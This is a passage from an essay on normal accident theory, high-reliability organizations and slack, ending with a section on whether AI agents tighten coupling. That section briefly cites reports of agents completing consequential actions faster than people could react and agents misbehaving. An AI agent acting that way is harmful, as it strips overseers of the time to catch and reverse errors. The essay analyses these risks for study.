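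Time for training is another form of slack, and it is easy to cut because nothing goes wrong that day. To save money, the Navy shortened one carrier's preparation for deployment by two weeks. The ship had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw that the risks to people and equipment were higher. The Enterprise ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, during an exercise that combined parts of what were usually two, and the researchers thought that combining them might have contributed. These two episodes are better evidence for the importance of slack than the good record is, because they show what happened to the same kind of organization when it had less. The evidence is still limited, since the researchers were relying on their impressions in the first case and suggested only a possible cause in the second. Rochlin and colleagues also warned that the Navy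 hates to admit that it isn't ready, which makes its officers unreliable defenders of training time.

New equipment can remove slack too. In *The Case for Experiential Knowledge* (1989), Rochlin reports that the sites worked hard to maintain redundancy, extra resources and buffers, but all were under pressure to modernize. Operators feared that better technology would use up their spare capacity by letting each of them handle more work. They also expected to have fewer small errors to learn from, and Rochlin thought that errors might then become rarer but more serious. He did not measure whether these concerns came true.

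### Authority that changes with the pace

In posing his dilemma, Perrow assumed that an organization has one structure at a time. La Porte and Paula Consolini replied in a 1991 article, *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, that high-reliability organizations change their structure with the pace of work.

- In normal work, people follow rank and written procedures.
- When the pace rises, decisions move to whoever has the relevant skill and information, and colleagues watch each other's work more closely.
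- In an emergency, people switch to roles that they have rehearsed in advance.

An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but its officers plan the next day's flights mostly by arguing and bargaining between units, and a superior decides only when they are stuck. During flight operations, events move too fast for anyone to ask permission up the chain of command. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck must stop operations immediately on seeing a danger, which cuts the deciding stage of recovery to almost no time. Officers may criticize the decision later, but they don't punish a sailor for being wrong, and they often publicly praise one who was right.

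Diablo Canyon had a similar rule. During refueling, radiation protection staff were expected to halt the work if they saw a dangerous practice. Each reactor earned the plant about $100,000 an hour when running, so a stop that delayed the restart was expensive. One of the staff admitted to La Porte and Thomas that calling a halt could be awkward.

These cases partly answer Perrow's dilemma by showing that people can work under strict discipline and still act on their own judgment when something looks wrong. But junior people mainly have the power to stop work, and stopping creates time only if it leaves the system in a safe state. A launch can wait, and so can a job near an open reactor. At Three Mile Island, the control rods had ended the fission within eight seconds, but the fuel kept heating the water, so the crew still had to take the right action, which is much harder than stopping work.

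The power also has no effect if nobody uses it. In 2001 the US submarine Greeneville struck a Japanese fishing vessel while surfacing. Roberts, writing in the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003), partly blames the silence of two crew members, a sonar operator and a technician. Their jobs required them to question their commanding officer's actions, and they did not. Roberts judged that the Greeneville went from high to low reliability within hours.

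### Conceptual slack

Schulman's paper *The Negotiated Order of Organizational Reliability* (1993) explains how managers can destroy slack while trying to make a plant safer. When money is short or the work speeds up, margins shrink and managers want fewer surprises, so the obvious response is to write a fixed rule for every action. Such rules make ordinary operations more predictable and work well for failures that somebody has foreseen. But they make it harder to recover from unforeseen failures, because they remove people's freedom to depart from the usual steps, which Schulman called control slack, and the disagreements that might reveal a wrong assumption behind the rules.

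Schulman called those disagreements conceptual slack, meaning that staff hold differing views of the same system, which keeps alternative diagnoses available. He drew the idea from the Diablo Canyon plant. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary of HRO ideas from Traficom, Finland's transport and communications agency, gives an example from Diablo Canyon. People at the plant reminded themselves that they had not yet experienced all the ways it could fail, nor worked them all out by reasoning.

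Suppose a gauge at such a plant shows an unexpected temperature. Operators who believe their procedures cover everything are likely to blame the gauge, as the operators of the Fermi reactor did in 1966. Those who expect unknown failures have a reason to keep considering a second explanation. A maintenance worker may then suspect a valve while an engineer suspects the coolant flow, and each can suggest a different check.

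Managers can also bring in differing views from outside. A senior radiation protection manager at Diablo Canyon told La Porte and Thomas that he handed visiting federal inspectors a list of the plant's four or five most serious problems and asked whether his solutions were working. This is his own account, and La Porte and Thomas do not claim the plant was typical of the 110 reactors then operating in the United States.

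Disagreement takes time. At Three Mile Island, the crew spent about two hours on a wrong diagnosis, so ten minutes of argument would have been well worth the time. A carrier crew can't argue during the last seconds of a landing, so it has to do so beforehand, in planning and training. Schulman's argument is also compatible with having rules. Rochlin and colleagues describe the Navy's written procedures as a record of past errors, from which people can learn what they must not do but little about how to make the whole ship work well.

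### The five habits

In 1999 Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld turned from the structure of these organizations to what their people do from moment to moment. They described five habits that they collectively called mindfulness. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, an online summary of their paper, lists all five. The last column of the table sorts them by their main contribution to recovery.

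| Habit | What people do | What it mainly creates |
|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation with failure | Treat every lapse and near miss as a sign of the health of the whole system | Time, because they notice trouble earlier |
| Reluctance to simplify | Keep several explanations in play and double-check | Options, in the form of other diagnoses |
| Sensitivity to operations | Maintain a shared, current picture of the work | Time, because they notice and understand sooner |
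| Commitment to resilience | Practice containing surprises and improvising | Options, in the form of other actions |
| Deference to expertise | Let decisions move to whoever knows most, whatever their rank | Time, because fewer people must approve |

The first habit depends on how managers treat bad news. A sailor on an aircraft carrier received a commendation for reporting a lost tool, even though the report grounded all the aircraft. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so an early report was worth the delay. An engineer who admitted a costly mistake received champagne. In an interview with Coutu, an editor at *Harvard Business Review*, Weick described operators in a nuclear control room who notice that an automatic system has not responded as expected, see that their procedure doesn't suit the situation, and switch to another. Noticing early gives them time, but it would do them little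 good without another procedure to use.

These habits mostly shorten the time needed to recover. They do much less than a wave-off or five miles of empty air to lengthen the time available. According to The Field Guide, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld held that mindfulness also loosens tight coupling, because people come to treat a technology as something they can interrupt and redirect. That is true only where a safe interruption exists. When a reactor core is losing its coolant, alertness helps operators use the available minutes better but doesn't give them more.

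### What the researchers claim against Perrow

Bourrier says Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* turned the two bodies of work into rivals, one optimistic and one pessimistic. La Porte rejected this and said his research could be seen as continuing Perrow's. Rochlin and colleagues had opened their 1987 article by granting that the idea of normal accidents seemed well grounded in experience and theory. They were puzzled that a few organizations did so much better than the theory led them to expect.

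They claim that some organizations run complex and apparently tightly coupled technology with very few serious failures, partly because of how people organize the work. Some critics reply that these sites were never tightly coupled. The group did not claim that accidents at such places are impossible, or that any hazardous organization could copy them. Rochlin worried that the label "high reliability" suggested a fixed standard that an organization had met for good, and thought "reliability-seeking" might have been better. The group also avoided giving advice, but consultants and managers were less cautious, and organizations from hospitals to trading firms have since adopted the habits or the label.

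The two views are therefore largely compatible. Perrow's premises imply that the yearly chance of a system accident never reaches zero, and the Berkeley findings suggest that good organization can make it much smaller. If it fell from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one accident in 400 plant-years would fall from 33 percent to about 4 percent. People living near a plant would be much safer, but Perrow might still find the risk unacceptable where a single accident could kill 100,000 people. These numbers do not come from the Berkeley studies, whose design makes it hard to tell how much the practices they describe contributed to the good record.

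The main difficulty is that the researchers selected sites for their success. Suppose twenty organizations each have a 5 percent chance of a serious accident every year. After ten years, about twelve will have had none, through luck alone. A researcher who visits three of the twelve will find capable people with interesting habits, and may conclude that the habits prevented accidents. The eight that had accidents might have had the same habits, but the researcher did not study them. Roberts concedes that most HRO researchers still choose their cases this way.

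Roberts also concedes that the team studied only parts of organizations. On the carriers it concentrated on flight operations, which are only one of a ship's hazardous tasks. Navigation is another, and the Enterprise ran aground because of a failure in navigation. Bourrier reports that Perrow also complained that the researchers had grown too close to the people they studied to judge them objectively. The 1987 article, published in the Navy's own journal, does call the Navy "our gracious host". But it also reports the shortened training and the grounding, and the researchers probably could not have learned how sailors listen for a wrong engine setting without spending a long time among them.

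Rochlin partly supplied a remedy for the selection problem in 1993, when he proposed defining these organizations mostly by what society demands of them. They must be both very safe and very productive to be allowed to continue, and they cannot rely on trial and error to learn, because the first error may leave no chance for another trial. A researcher could choose organizations by those demands without looking at their accident records, observe their habits, and then compare the safer ones with the others. The Berkeley group never set out to do this. Its studies are good evidence that people can keep time and alternatives available in fast, hazardous work, but much weaker evidence of how many accidents this prevents.

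## The case that designers and workload decide how tightly a system is coupled

The Berkeley researchers credited their sites' good safety records largely to the way people worked there. Some engineers instead think the sites were safe because their designers had made them loosely coupled. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that Perrow and the Berkeley group both treat coupling as a fixed property of an industry, although engineers usually choose how much of it to build in. Researchers who study hospitals and overloaded crews add that coupling also changes with workload, so a system can be loose one month and tight the next.

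### What engineers can do besides adding backups

Perrow thought the usual safety measures are self-defeating because they make a system more complex. Leveson and colleagues agree with him about redundancy. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, had two rubber seals, called O-rings, at the joint that leaked. The failure of one led to the failure of the other, and confidence in the spare had helped persuade managers to launch in cold weather.

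But they rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a design safe. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove unnecessary parts, separate parts that don't need to affect each other, or make a process easier to monitor and control. They can fit an interlock, a device that blocks a dangerous combination, such as a switch that cuts the power when someone opens the door to a high-voltage source. They can shape plugs so that the wrong wires won't connect. Many of these measures make a system simpler.

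Removing a hazard eliminates the deadline for recovery, separating parts lengthens the time available, and better instruments shorten the time needed. At Three Mile Island, a sensor showing the relief valve's actual position would probably have helped the crew more than another emergency pump, because they had cut back the pumps they already had.

Perrow could answer that engineers cannot design against a failure nobody has imagined. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, a blunter paper by three of the same four researchers, uses the example of lifeboats to answer this. A shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way the ship might sink. They don't keep the ship afloat, but they give the people aboard more time to survive. This is a good answer where designers have foreseen the harm, if not its cause, and people have somewhere to escape to.

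Leveson and colleagues concede that loosely coupled designs are often less efficient and may not do the job acceptably. In Perrow's comparison of reactors, the steam generators of one rival design took at least ten times as long to boil dry as those of the Babcock & Wilcox design. Both plants used nuclear fission to boil water, so the physics did not dictate the shorter time. An accident that Perrow would call inevitable may therefore result from a decision about how much output or convenience to give up for looser coupling.

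Giving engineers more time sometimes delays a project only slightly. The same researchers simulated NASA's program to return people to the Moon and found that pushing engineers to work faster shortened the schedule by less than 2 percent. The gain was small mostly because the pressure caused more rework. It also made the design much less safe. Early attention to safety improved both the schedule and the budget. These results come from a model, and they concern development work, where mistakes that nobody catches early cause delays later.

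### Accidents in which nothing fails

Perrow defined a system accident as an interaction of failures. Leveson and colleagues object that parts can also cause an accident while working as specified. When the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs during descent, the movement produced brief false signals, which engineers knew to be normal. The software treated them as a sign of landing and shut down the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. The legs, software and engines had all met their requirements, but the designers had missed how they would interact.

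Reliable parts therefore do not guarantee a safe system. By one calculation, plants of the Chernobyl design averaged 10,000 years between failures. Leveson instead treats safety as a control problem. Designers identify limits the system must stay within, such as a minimum distance between aircraft, and make sure someone or something enforces each limit and receives accurate information about it. An accident can happen when a controller, human or automatic, has an incorrect model of the process. The lander's software registered a landing that had not happened, and the crew at Three Mile Island wrongly believed that the reactor had too much water.

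The objection that accidents can happen without any failure widens Perrow's theory more than it refutes it, because it gives designers even more combinations to check. Radio signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so nobody could have corrected the lander's error in time, however quickly they noticed it.

### Does Perrow's chart match the accident record?

Leveson and colleagues expected that if Perrow was right, the systems he classed as complex and tightly coupled would have the worst safety records. But no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash, while mining, which he classed as loosely coupled, has long been dangerous.

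This comparison is weaker than it looks because Perrow's prediction was about system accidents, which he considered rare, and many deaths in mines may come from ordinary component failures. The engineers also cite chemical plants as a dangerous kind of manufacturing. Perrow put manufacturing in his safest cell, but he put chemical plants in the most dangerous one, so their high accident rate fits his theory.

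The engineers' criticism of how Perrow placed systems on his chart is more damaging. He gave each industry a single position, although designs within an industry vary. He also acknowledged in a footnote that he might have judged coupling partly from a rough idea of how often each system had accidents. If he did, the chart cannot count as evidence that coupling causes accidents. The engineers would classify individual designs by their features, not their accident records. They believe this would move several systems, including spacecraft. They describe spacecraft designers as favoring conservative, loosely coupled designs, though the Mars Polar Lander does not fit that description.

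### Were the high-reliability sites loosely coupled?

Air traffic control is the engineers' main example. Its designers divided the airspace into sectors and each flight into phases, and they limited the interactions between these parts mainly to handing an aircraft from one controller to the next. This helps keep one controller's overload or mistake from spreading. The rules also reserve different parts of the airspace for different kinds of flying, such as flight by sight and flight by instruments. Within a sector, controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake before it causes harm.

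Distance alone would not be enough. Two aircraft flying straight at each other at 450 miles an hour each would close a five-mile gap in 20 seconds. The separate routes make such an encounter unlikely, and cockpit warning devices alert pilots if it happens anyway. The engineers and Perrow largely agree on this example.

Leveson and colleagues make a similar case about aircraft carriers. The Berkeley researchers watched carriers in peacetime, when a captain could delay flights, divert aircraft or cancel operations in bad weather without serious consequences. Even the junior sailor's power to stop a landing safely depends on the surroundings. A carrier usually operates in nearly empty airspace, so an aircraft that breaks off its landing is unlikely to meet another one. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. The pilot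 cannot see the whole traffic pattern, so the people who design the runways and procedures have to fix the problem.

*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* concludes that the safe records of these sites support Perrow, because the sites are relatively simple and loosely coupled, and he expected such systems to be safe. To show that conditions matter, it claims that combat stress harmed naval operations, citing the cruiser USS Vincennes's shooting down of an Iranian airliner and the grounding of the USS Enterprise. The Vincennes is a fair example, but the Enterprise ran aground during an exercise, which suggests that peacetime carriers were not always as relaxed as the paper implies.

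They also argue that the sites were not interactively complex, because La Porte and Consolini had described people there as having "nearly full knowledge" of their technology. The space shuttle, in contrast, flew with more than 3,000 waivers, each allowing a flight despite a problem that engineers had not completely resolved. Many organizations have to accept this much uncertainty. But La Porte and Consolini also wrote that the people at these sites feared being lulled into thinking they had prepared for everything, which suggests that their knowledge was incomplete.

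The Berkeley group does not seem to have answered the charge of loose coupling directly. The closest thing to a reply is Rochlin's proposal to define these organizations by the demands on them. One of his criteria, as listed by Roberts, is that the organization must manage complex technology in real time while staying flexible enough to handle events it can predict only in outline. By these criteria, a loosely coupled system can still need an exceptional organization. The Berkeley researchers could add that aircraft stay separated only as long as controllers keep them apart, and that someone has to resist each proposal to fit in more flights.

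Diablo Canyon is the best counterexample from the Berkeley studies. The engineers' list of the sites behind the high-reliability claims includes aircraft carriers, air traffic control, electricity grids and firefighting teams, but omits this nuclear plant, which belongs in Perrow's most dangerous cell. One plant's record over a few years is weak evidence about rare accidents, though, and the engineers seem right that much of the slack at the other sites came from design and circumstances. Designers can still use Perrow's two properties as warnings, but his chart is a poor guide to what a particular plant must be like. The Berkeley studies are still useful for understanding how people preserve slack once they have it.

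### A hospital without a spare bed

Designers set the slack that a system starts with, and people can then use it up. Leveson and colleagues noted that systems often drift toward a state in which a small deviation can cause a catastrophe, an idea they took from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. His work also influenced resilience engineering, which studies how people and organizations adapt to conditions that nobody planned for. The two schools have since disagreed, and Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, objects that Erik Hollnagel, a leading figure in resilience engineering, describes a kind of traditional safety engineering that engineers have not practiced for at least 70 years. But the resilience researchers' work on changing workload adds something that a study of the design alone would miss.

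*Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) takes its title from the condition that the operators at Three Mile Island had learned to avoid, in which a boiler is full of water and has no steam to act as a cushion. Steam can compress and so absorb a change in pressure. Empty beds are a hospital's equivalent of the steam.

In a large American hospital, a routine operation was nearly over when a nurse called the recovery room to arrange the patient's transfer. The recovery room was full, and one patient there should have gone straight to intensive care, which was also full. A patient in intensive care was well enough to move to an ordinary ward, but the bed there was still occupied by a man who was ready to go home and was waiting for a relative to collect him. A delay in collecting him could therefore hold up the operating room.

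The hospital stayed in this state for about five weeks. Staff matched each new surgical patient with someone they expected to discharge, and senior managers began to help decide how individual beds were used. Elsewhere, a team had anesthetized a patient before an intensive care bed was free, because starting early had become routine. The patient due to leave that bed got worse. The team noticed in time to stop the operation, but the surgical patient had already undergone anesthesia unnecessarily.

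The two hospitals became more tightly coupled as their beds filled, though no one had redesigned either building. With some beds free, the units ran largely independently, and a full intensive care unit could leave new patients in the emergency or recovery room for a while. With every bed full, each unit depended on the next one. Cook and Rasmussen therefore describe hospitals as usually loosely coupled, while AHRQ's notice of Perrow's book classed them as tightly coupled. Both descriptions can be right about the same hospital, depending on how full it is that week.

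They explain the drift with a model of three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organization runs out of money; beyond the second, the staff have more work than they can do; and beyond the third, accidents happen. Pressure to save money and effort pushes the organization away from the first two and toward the third. Nobody knows exactly where the accident boundary is, so people set a safety margin in front of it. When they cross the margin and nothing bad happens, they tend to move it closer to the boundary. Going solid makes this more dangerous because small events, such as a late discharge, then move the organization a long way.

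Staff also respond in ways that prolong the problem. A nurse may delay the next admission by saying that an empty bed is being cleaned. A doctor may keep a recovered patient in intensive care until another of the doctor's patients needs the bed. Both create slack for themselves because the hospital has none, but holding back beds keeps the hospital full.

Computers can also make a system more tightly coupled. Cook and Rasmussen called information technology a potent form of coupling. *Why digital health fails silently* (2026) describes how shared digital systems let a local fault, such as a mistaken patient identity, spread to many patients or services.

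Cook and Rasmussen argue from cases and do not compare accident counts in full and less full hospitals. Their claim that going solid makes accidents more likely and recovery harder is plausible, but they wrote that there was little research on going solid and no good measure of it yet.

### How waiting grows with workload

A simple queue shows why the change can be so abrupt. Suppose one engineer checks alarms, and each check takes 10 minutes on average. If *u* is the share of time the engineer is busy, the average wait before a check begins is

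average wait = service time × *u* / (1 − *u*).

The formula assumes that alarms arrive randomly and independently, at a steady average rate. Check times also vary randomly (exponentially, in the usual version), so most checks are short and a few are very long. The engineer takes alarms in order, no alarm leaves the queue, and *u* stays below 1. The results are averages over a long period.

Suppose also that the engineer must finish checking each alarm within one hour. The same assumptions then give the share of alarms not checked in time.

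| Share of time busy | Average wait | Average wait plus check | Alarms not finished within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 minutes | 20 minutes | 5% |
| 80% | 40 minutes | 50 minutes | 30% |
| 90% | 90 minutes | 100 minutes | 55% |
| 95% | 190 minutes | 200 minutes | 74% |

The engineer's speed and the urgency of the alarms are the same in every row, and only the idle time differs. Raising the engineer's busy time from 50 to 80 percent adds 30 minutes to the average wait, while raising it from 90 to 95 percent adds 100 minutes.

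Real work rarely fits all these assumptions. If every check took exactly 10 minutes, the waits would be half as long. An engineer who could spot the urgent alarms and take them first would get to those much sooner. Waits would be longer if alarms arrived in bursts, as they did at Three Mile Island. But in all these cases, waits grow faster and faster as idle time disappears, provided the work stays irregular.

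### When the backlog slows people down

The engineer in this example never tires or panics, so the queue always recovers if the load falls. In *Disaster Dynamics*, Rudolph and Repenning (2002) modeled people whose performance suffers when unfinished work piles up. They began with two disasters. In 1977 two Boeing 747s collided on the runway at Tenerife, killing 583 people. A diverted flight, a duty-time limit, drifting cloud and garbled radio messages had repeatedly interrupted one of the crews. In 1988 the crew of the Vincennes had seven minutes to identify an approaching aircraft while fighting gunboats and dealing with a jammed gun. They shot down the aircraft, which was an airliner with 290 people aboard.

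In the model, interruptions arrive, wait and leave when someone deals with them correctly. All of them are familiar problems that the crew knows how to solve. The model compares how fast the crew needs to work with how fast it normally works:

stress = (interruptions pending / time in which the crew wants to clear them) / normal rate.

The crew normally clears 10 interruptions a minute. If 10 are pending and the crew wants to clear them in one minute, stress is 1. With 20 pending, stress is 2. Moderate stress makes the crew faster, so the backlog shrinks. Beyond a certain level, more stress slows the crew, so the backlog grows and stress rises further. The tipping point is the stress level beyond which the crew can no longer catch up when interruptions arrive at the usual rate.

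Rudolph and Repenning doubled the rate of interruptions for one minute, and their simulated crew recovered. When they raised the rate by 120 percent for one minute, the crew sped up briefly, then slowed down and collapsed long after the rate had returned to normal. If 10 interruptions arrive in a normal minute, the larger increase added only two more interruptions than the smaller one.

Irregular arrivals had a similar effect. When arrivals averaged 10 a minute with a standard deviation of 1, the crew coped throughout the run, but with a standard deviation of 2 it coped for more than 50 minutes and then collapsed within a few. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations at each of twelve levels of variation. Even at the lowest level, the time to collapse ranged from 78 to 15,000 minutes, so a long quiet period was weak evidence of safety. As the average load rose, the normal working level and the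 tipping point moved closer together, until the slightest disturbance could cause a collapse.

The tipping point in the simulations follows directly from the assumptions that unresolved interruptions accumulate and that a large enough backlog lowers performance. The model bases its link between stress and performance on the Yerkes-Dodson law, which two psychologists derived from giving electric shocks to mice. Critics doubt that the results carry over to other situations, but Rudolph and Repenning reply that the law has better support for urgent tasks that people must finish in minutes or hours. They did not fit the model to measurements of a real crew, so the figure of 120 percent has no meaning outside the model. Others could check the warning pattern they propose, in which people work faster as the backlog rises, then slow down while it is still rising.

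Rudolph and Repenning's advice partly conflicts with Schulman's case for conceptual slack. Stopping to question a diagnosis takes time, and near the tipping point that delay can cause the collapse. Climbers on Everest often set a turnaround time in advance because they won't be able to judge it well near the summit. Rudolph and Repenning think people should debate such a rule before the climb and then follow it.

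Reducing the load can also help. One night, several aircraft with mechanical trouble were waiting to land on a carrier, and the crew sent the one in the worst condition to an airfield ashore. That aircraft, worth $38 million, ran out of fuel on the way and was lost, though its two pilots ejected safely. Weick and Roberts had attributed the loss to a breakdown in teamwork. Rudolph and Repenning suggest that sending the aircraft away may have saved the others, which all landed safely. One night is not enough evidence to tell which interpretation is correct.

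Many emergencies are both unfamiliar and urgent, so neither strict rules nor open discussion is enough on its own. In early observations of simulated medical crises, trainee doctors who had to name four or five symptoms and possible causes aloud often found a better solution in less than two minutes. That delay is acceptable when treatment can wait ten minutes, but too long when it can wait only one.

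### Why slack looks like waste

A manager sees that the engineer in the queue example is idle for a fifth of the day. Raising the busy share from 80 to 95 percent gets about 19 percent more work for the same salary. The average wait becomes nearly five times as long, but that may not appear in any budget, and most alarms turn out to be harmless. Cook and Rasmussen point out that a full hospital can do well financially because it spreads its fixed costs over more patients. They cite a "law of stretched systems", under which people soon use any improvement to do more work, until the system is at capacity again.

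Rayo and Saurin (2019), in *Making Room for Slack*, describe how people see a fixed reserve as waste and pressure builds to use it for something else. Lean management, which aims to remove every activity and stock that adds no value, can make this worse. Saurin (2017), in *Removing Waste While Preserving Slack*, warns that lean methods can use up the slack that complex projects such as construction need to handle surprises. He argues that lean has no solid theory of slack and treats it mainly as time and inventories. A manager who treats slack this way could easily overlook other forms of it, such as a nurse who can do two jobs or a colleague who doubts the diagnosis.

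Some spare capacity is waste. An empty hospital bed, for example, is little use without a nurse. In *A framework for the analysis of slack in socio-technical systems*, Saurin and Werle (2017) offer an eleven-step method for telling which reserves matter.

- Analysts put resources of different kinds, which might include people, equipment and time, into one classification and assess them with one metric.
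- They identify the sources of variability, meaning the things that can depart from plan, and rank them by how well the existing slack covers each.
- They include slack and variability that nobody designed, which arise as people organize their own work.

Saurin and Werle tried the method in a hospital's maternity ward. Births come at irregular times, so a ward with plenty of beds but too few midwives might be poorly covered against several births at once. Counting the slack that staff create for themselves also matters, because an official inventory would miss slack such as a bed that a nurse claims is being cleaned. The ranking gives managers a reason to keep one reserve and cut another. A trial in one ward shows that people can use the method, but testing whether organizations with better-covered variability have fewer accidents would require a statistical comparison.

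Rayo and Saurin also suggest letting units borrow reserves when they need them, which costs more to design but less to run. The queue example supports this. When two engineers have separate queues and are each busy 80 percent of the time, alarms wait 40 minutes on average. If they share one queue, the average wait falls to about 18 minutes. But sharing also connects the two jobs, so a surge of alarms in one delays the other. The hospital's units had similarly been borrowing beds from each other, so one man's wait for a ride home held up an operating room.

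## Do AI agents tighten coupling? The case for and the case against

When a hospital fills up, its units become tightly coupled even though nobody has redesigned them. AI agents might also tighten coupling in offices and software companies by removing the waits between one person's work and the next. But they might instead loosen it, because an agent can monitor a system all night and may diagnose a fault in minutes, which leaves people more of the available time for recovery.

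### AI on Perrow's chart

*Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy, 2023) added AI to Perrow's chart of interactions and coupling. It classed the AI of the time as highly complex but loosely coupled, because few systems connected one model to another. The three writers expected later systems to be tightly coupled as well, which would place them in the same cell of the chart as nuclear plants.

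Most of their evidence was about connections. Machine translation once ran in separate steps, and a check on each could stop an error. A single neural network now does the whole job without those checks. In another example, children ordered toys online without their parents realizing, using a voice assistant that had access to a credit card. They also argued that if a person and a model make errors at the same rate per task, the faster of the two makes more errors per hour.

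Bianchi and colleagues defined coupling as how far parts are connected and depend on each other, which is looser than Perrow's meaning. Two models can be connected and still have a day's delay between them. Their examples show that errors can travel from one system to another, but not that they travel too fast for anyone to stop. They also treated Chernobyl as a normal accident, though Perrow excluded it from that category. Their remedy fits Perrow's meaning of coupling better because it restores a delay. For a self-driving car controlled partly by a language model, they suggested a screen that asks the user to confirm an operation.

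### Perrow's list, applied to agents

Perrow's first criterion for tight coupling is that a process cannot be delayed. Agents remove many delays, and *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of reported incidents, includes "compressed intervals", in which agents completed consequential actions faster than anyone could reasonably react. But most office work can still wait. An agent that pays an invoice in two seconds could also hold it until tomorrow. Delay becomes impossible only when others start to depend on the speed, for example when a factory cuts its stock of parts because its agents now reorder them within seconds.

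Agents seem more loosely coupled than the software they replace in how their steps are ordered. An ordinary program follows a fixed sequence, while an agent chooses its next step and can try another if the first fails. This makes the agent's behavior harder to predict, so the system may become more complex as its coupling loosens.

Perrow also asked whether there is more than one way to reach the goal. Ten people checking a contract will work in somewhat different ways, so they seldom all miss the same clause, but ten agents running on the same model may well all miss it, which would be a common-mode failure. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (2025), by the resilience engineering researcher Woods, summarizes a related finding from aviation. Rayo and others reanalyzed eighteen incidents and accidents and found that hidden links between automated systems could make separate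 backups behave like a single point of failure.

People who work with the same model may also start to think alike. *The Competence Shadow* (2026) argues that engineers who review an AI system's list of possible hazards will mostly check the listed hazards rather than look for missing ones, because checking has a clear end and shows visible progress. The list then comes to define what counts as a hazard. Schulman's conceptual slack would shrink as a result, even if the number of engineers stayed the same. The argument is theoretical, and testing it would require comparing engineers who work with and without the list.

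To many recent writers, the case for tightening seems strongest for slack in personnel. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) warns of "capability erosion", in which people who rely on AI for a long time lose the skills they would need to take over. It also describes chains of agents in which each agent's output is the next one's input, while people have a growing amount of work to check. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay on losing control of AI that takes its title from a book by Leveson, adds that automating AI research would leave fewer people to scrutinize decisions or report wrongdoing, and could create more single points of failure.

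Staff who remain may get less time. *The Competence Shadow* represents this with a factor γ between 0 and 1:

effective human capability = γ × baseline capability.

If capability means the share of hazards an engineer finds, someone who would find 80 percent with enough time finds only 60 percent when γ is 0.75. Managers might shorten the schedule because the AI does its part of the analysis quickly. The time pressure also makes engineers rely more on the AI's list, so the two effects reinforce each other.

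Perrow's last two rows concern buffers and substitutes that nobody planned. Human slowness is one of them.

### Human slowness as an unplanned buffer

Suppose a clerk enters an invoice for $90,000 instead of $9,000. A supervisor gets to it after three hours and approves it without noticing. The payments office gets to it three hours later and sends the money. The clerk had six hours to remember the slip over lunch, and the supplier had six hours to call about something else and mention the price. If agents do the second and third jobs and each starts within 20 seconds, the money leaves after 40 seconds. In general,

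time available = the waits between steps + the time in which the final action can still be undone.

Agents can reduce the waits almost to zero, but they don't change how long the bank can recall the payment. If that is a day, the company loses about six of its 30 hours of recovery time, but it loses nearly all of its recovery time if the bank can't recall the payment.

Nobody added the six-hour delay as a safety measure, so nobody is likely to list it as something the new system must replace. Once it is gone, only deliberate buffers remain, and designers build those for failures they can foresee. A $50,000 payment limit would stop this invoice but not a $9,000 payment to the wrong supplier, which the clerk might also have caught during the delay.

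*Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues more sweepingly that as speed, coupling and optimization increase, "stabilizing frictions disappear". Its examples include the stock market's flash crash of 2010 and the Soviet false alarm of 1983, when a warning system reported American missiles that did not exist. The 1983 case is partly evidence against this, because the machines left the officer on duty less time, but still enough to doubt the warning and report it as false.

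Slow human decisions can also do harm. In the business book *No One Works Here*, Cheek (2026) treats the time managers take to summarize and debate information as "latency" that companies should remove. He argues that the market has moved by the time a decision comes back down. Delay can harm safety too. When the accident at Three Mile Island happened, a warning memo from Babcock & Wilcox had still not reached the plants. A delay between an error and its harm gives people time to act, but they lose some of that time if the response to a warning is slow. Agents can remove both kinds of delay, so an organization could gain or lose depending on where its delays were.

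Deliberate buffers may not last either. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) places AI development in the tradition of Perrow and Sagan and applies an idea from a study of the Challenger disaster, that people who repeatedly break a safety rule without bad results come to see the breach as normal. Similarly, an approval step can seem unnecessary after it has passed a thousand harmless actions.

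### When faster drafts slow the work

People who check agents' work can become the bottleneck. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a workflow in which AI produces first drafts faster, but some errors survive human review and have to be corrected later. The workflow can slow down abruptly once it passes a threshold, much as traffic suddenly jams when it becomes dense enough.

A simple calculation, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows where such a threshold comes from. A reviewer spends 10 minutes on each draft. One draft in twenty still contains an error afterwards, and each of these errors later costs the same reviewer an hour. The average draft therefore takes

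10 + 0.05 × 60 = 13 minutes

of the reviewer's time, which allows at most 4.6 drafts an hour. With people writing three drafts an hour, the reviewer is busy 65 percent of the time. If agents raise this to five, the backlog grows for as long as they keep that pace. The reviewer can catch up only by checking less carefully, and then more errors get through and more corrections come back.

So even if each error leaves as much time for recovery as before, it can take longer to find in a large volume of output. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) adds that an agent's errors may take longer to repair, since the agent can take many steps based on an early mistake. The paper accepts that accurate agents could make people more efficient. A lower error rate would help in the example above, and with no errors left in the drafts, the reviewer could handle six an hour.

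### How agents can give time back

The opposing case is that agents can also reduce the time needed.

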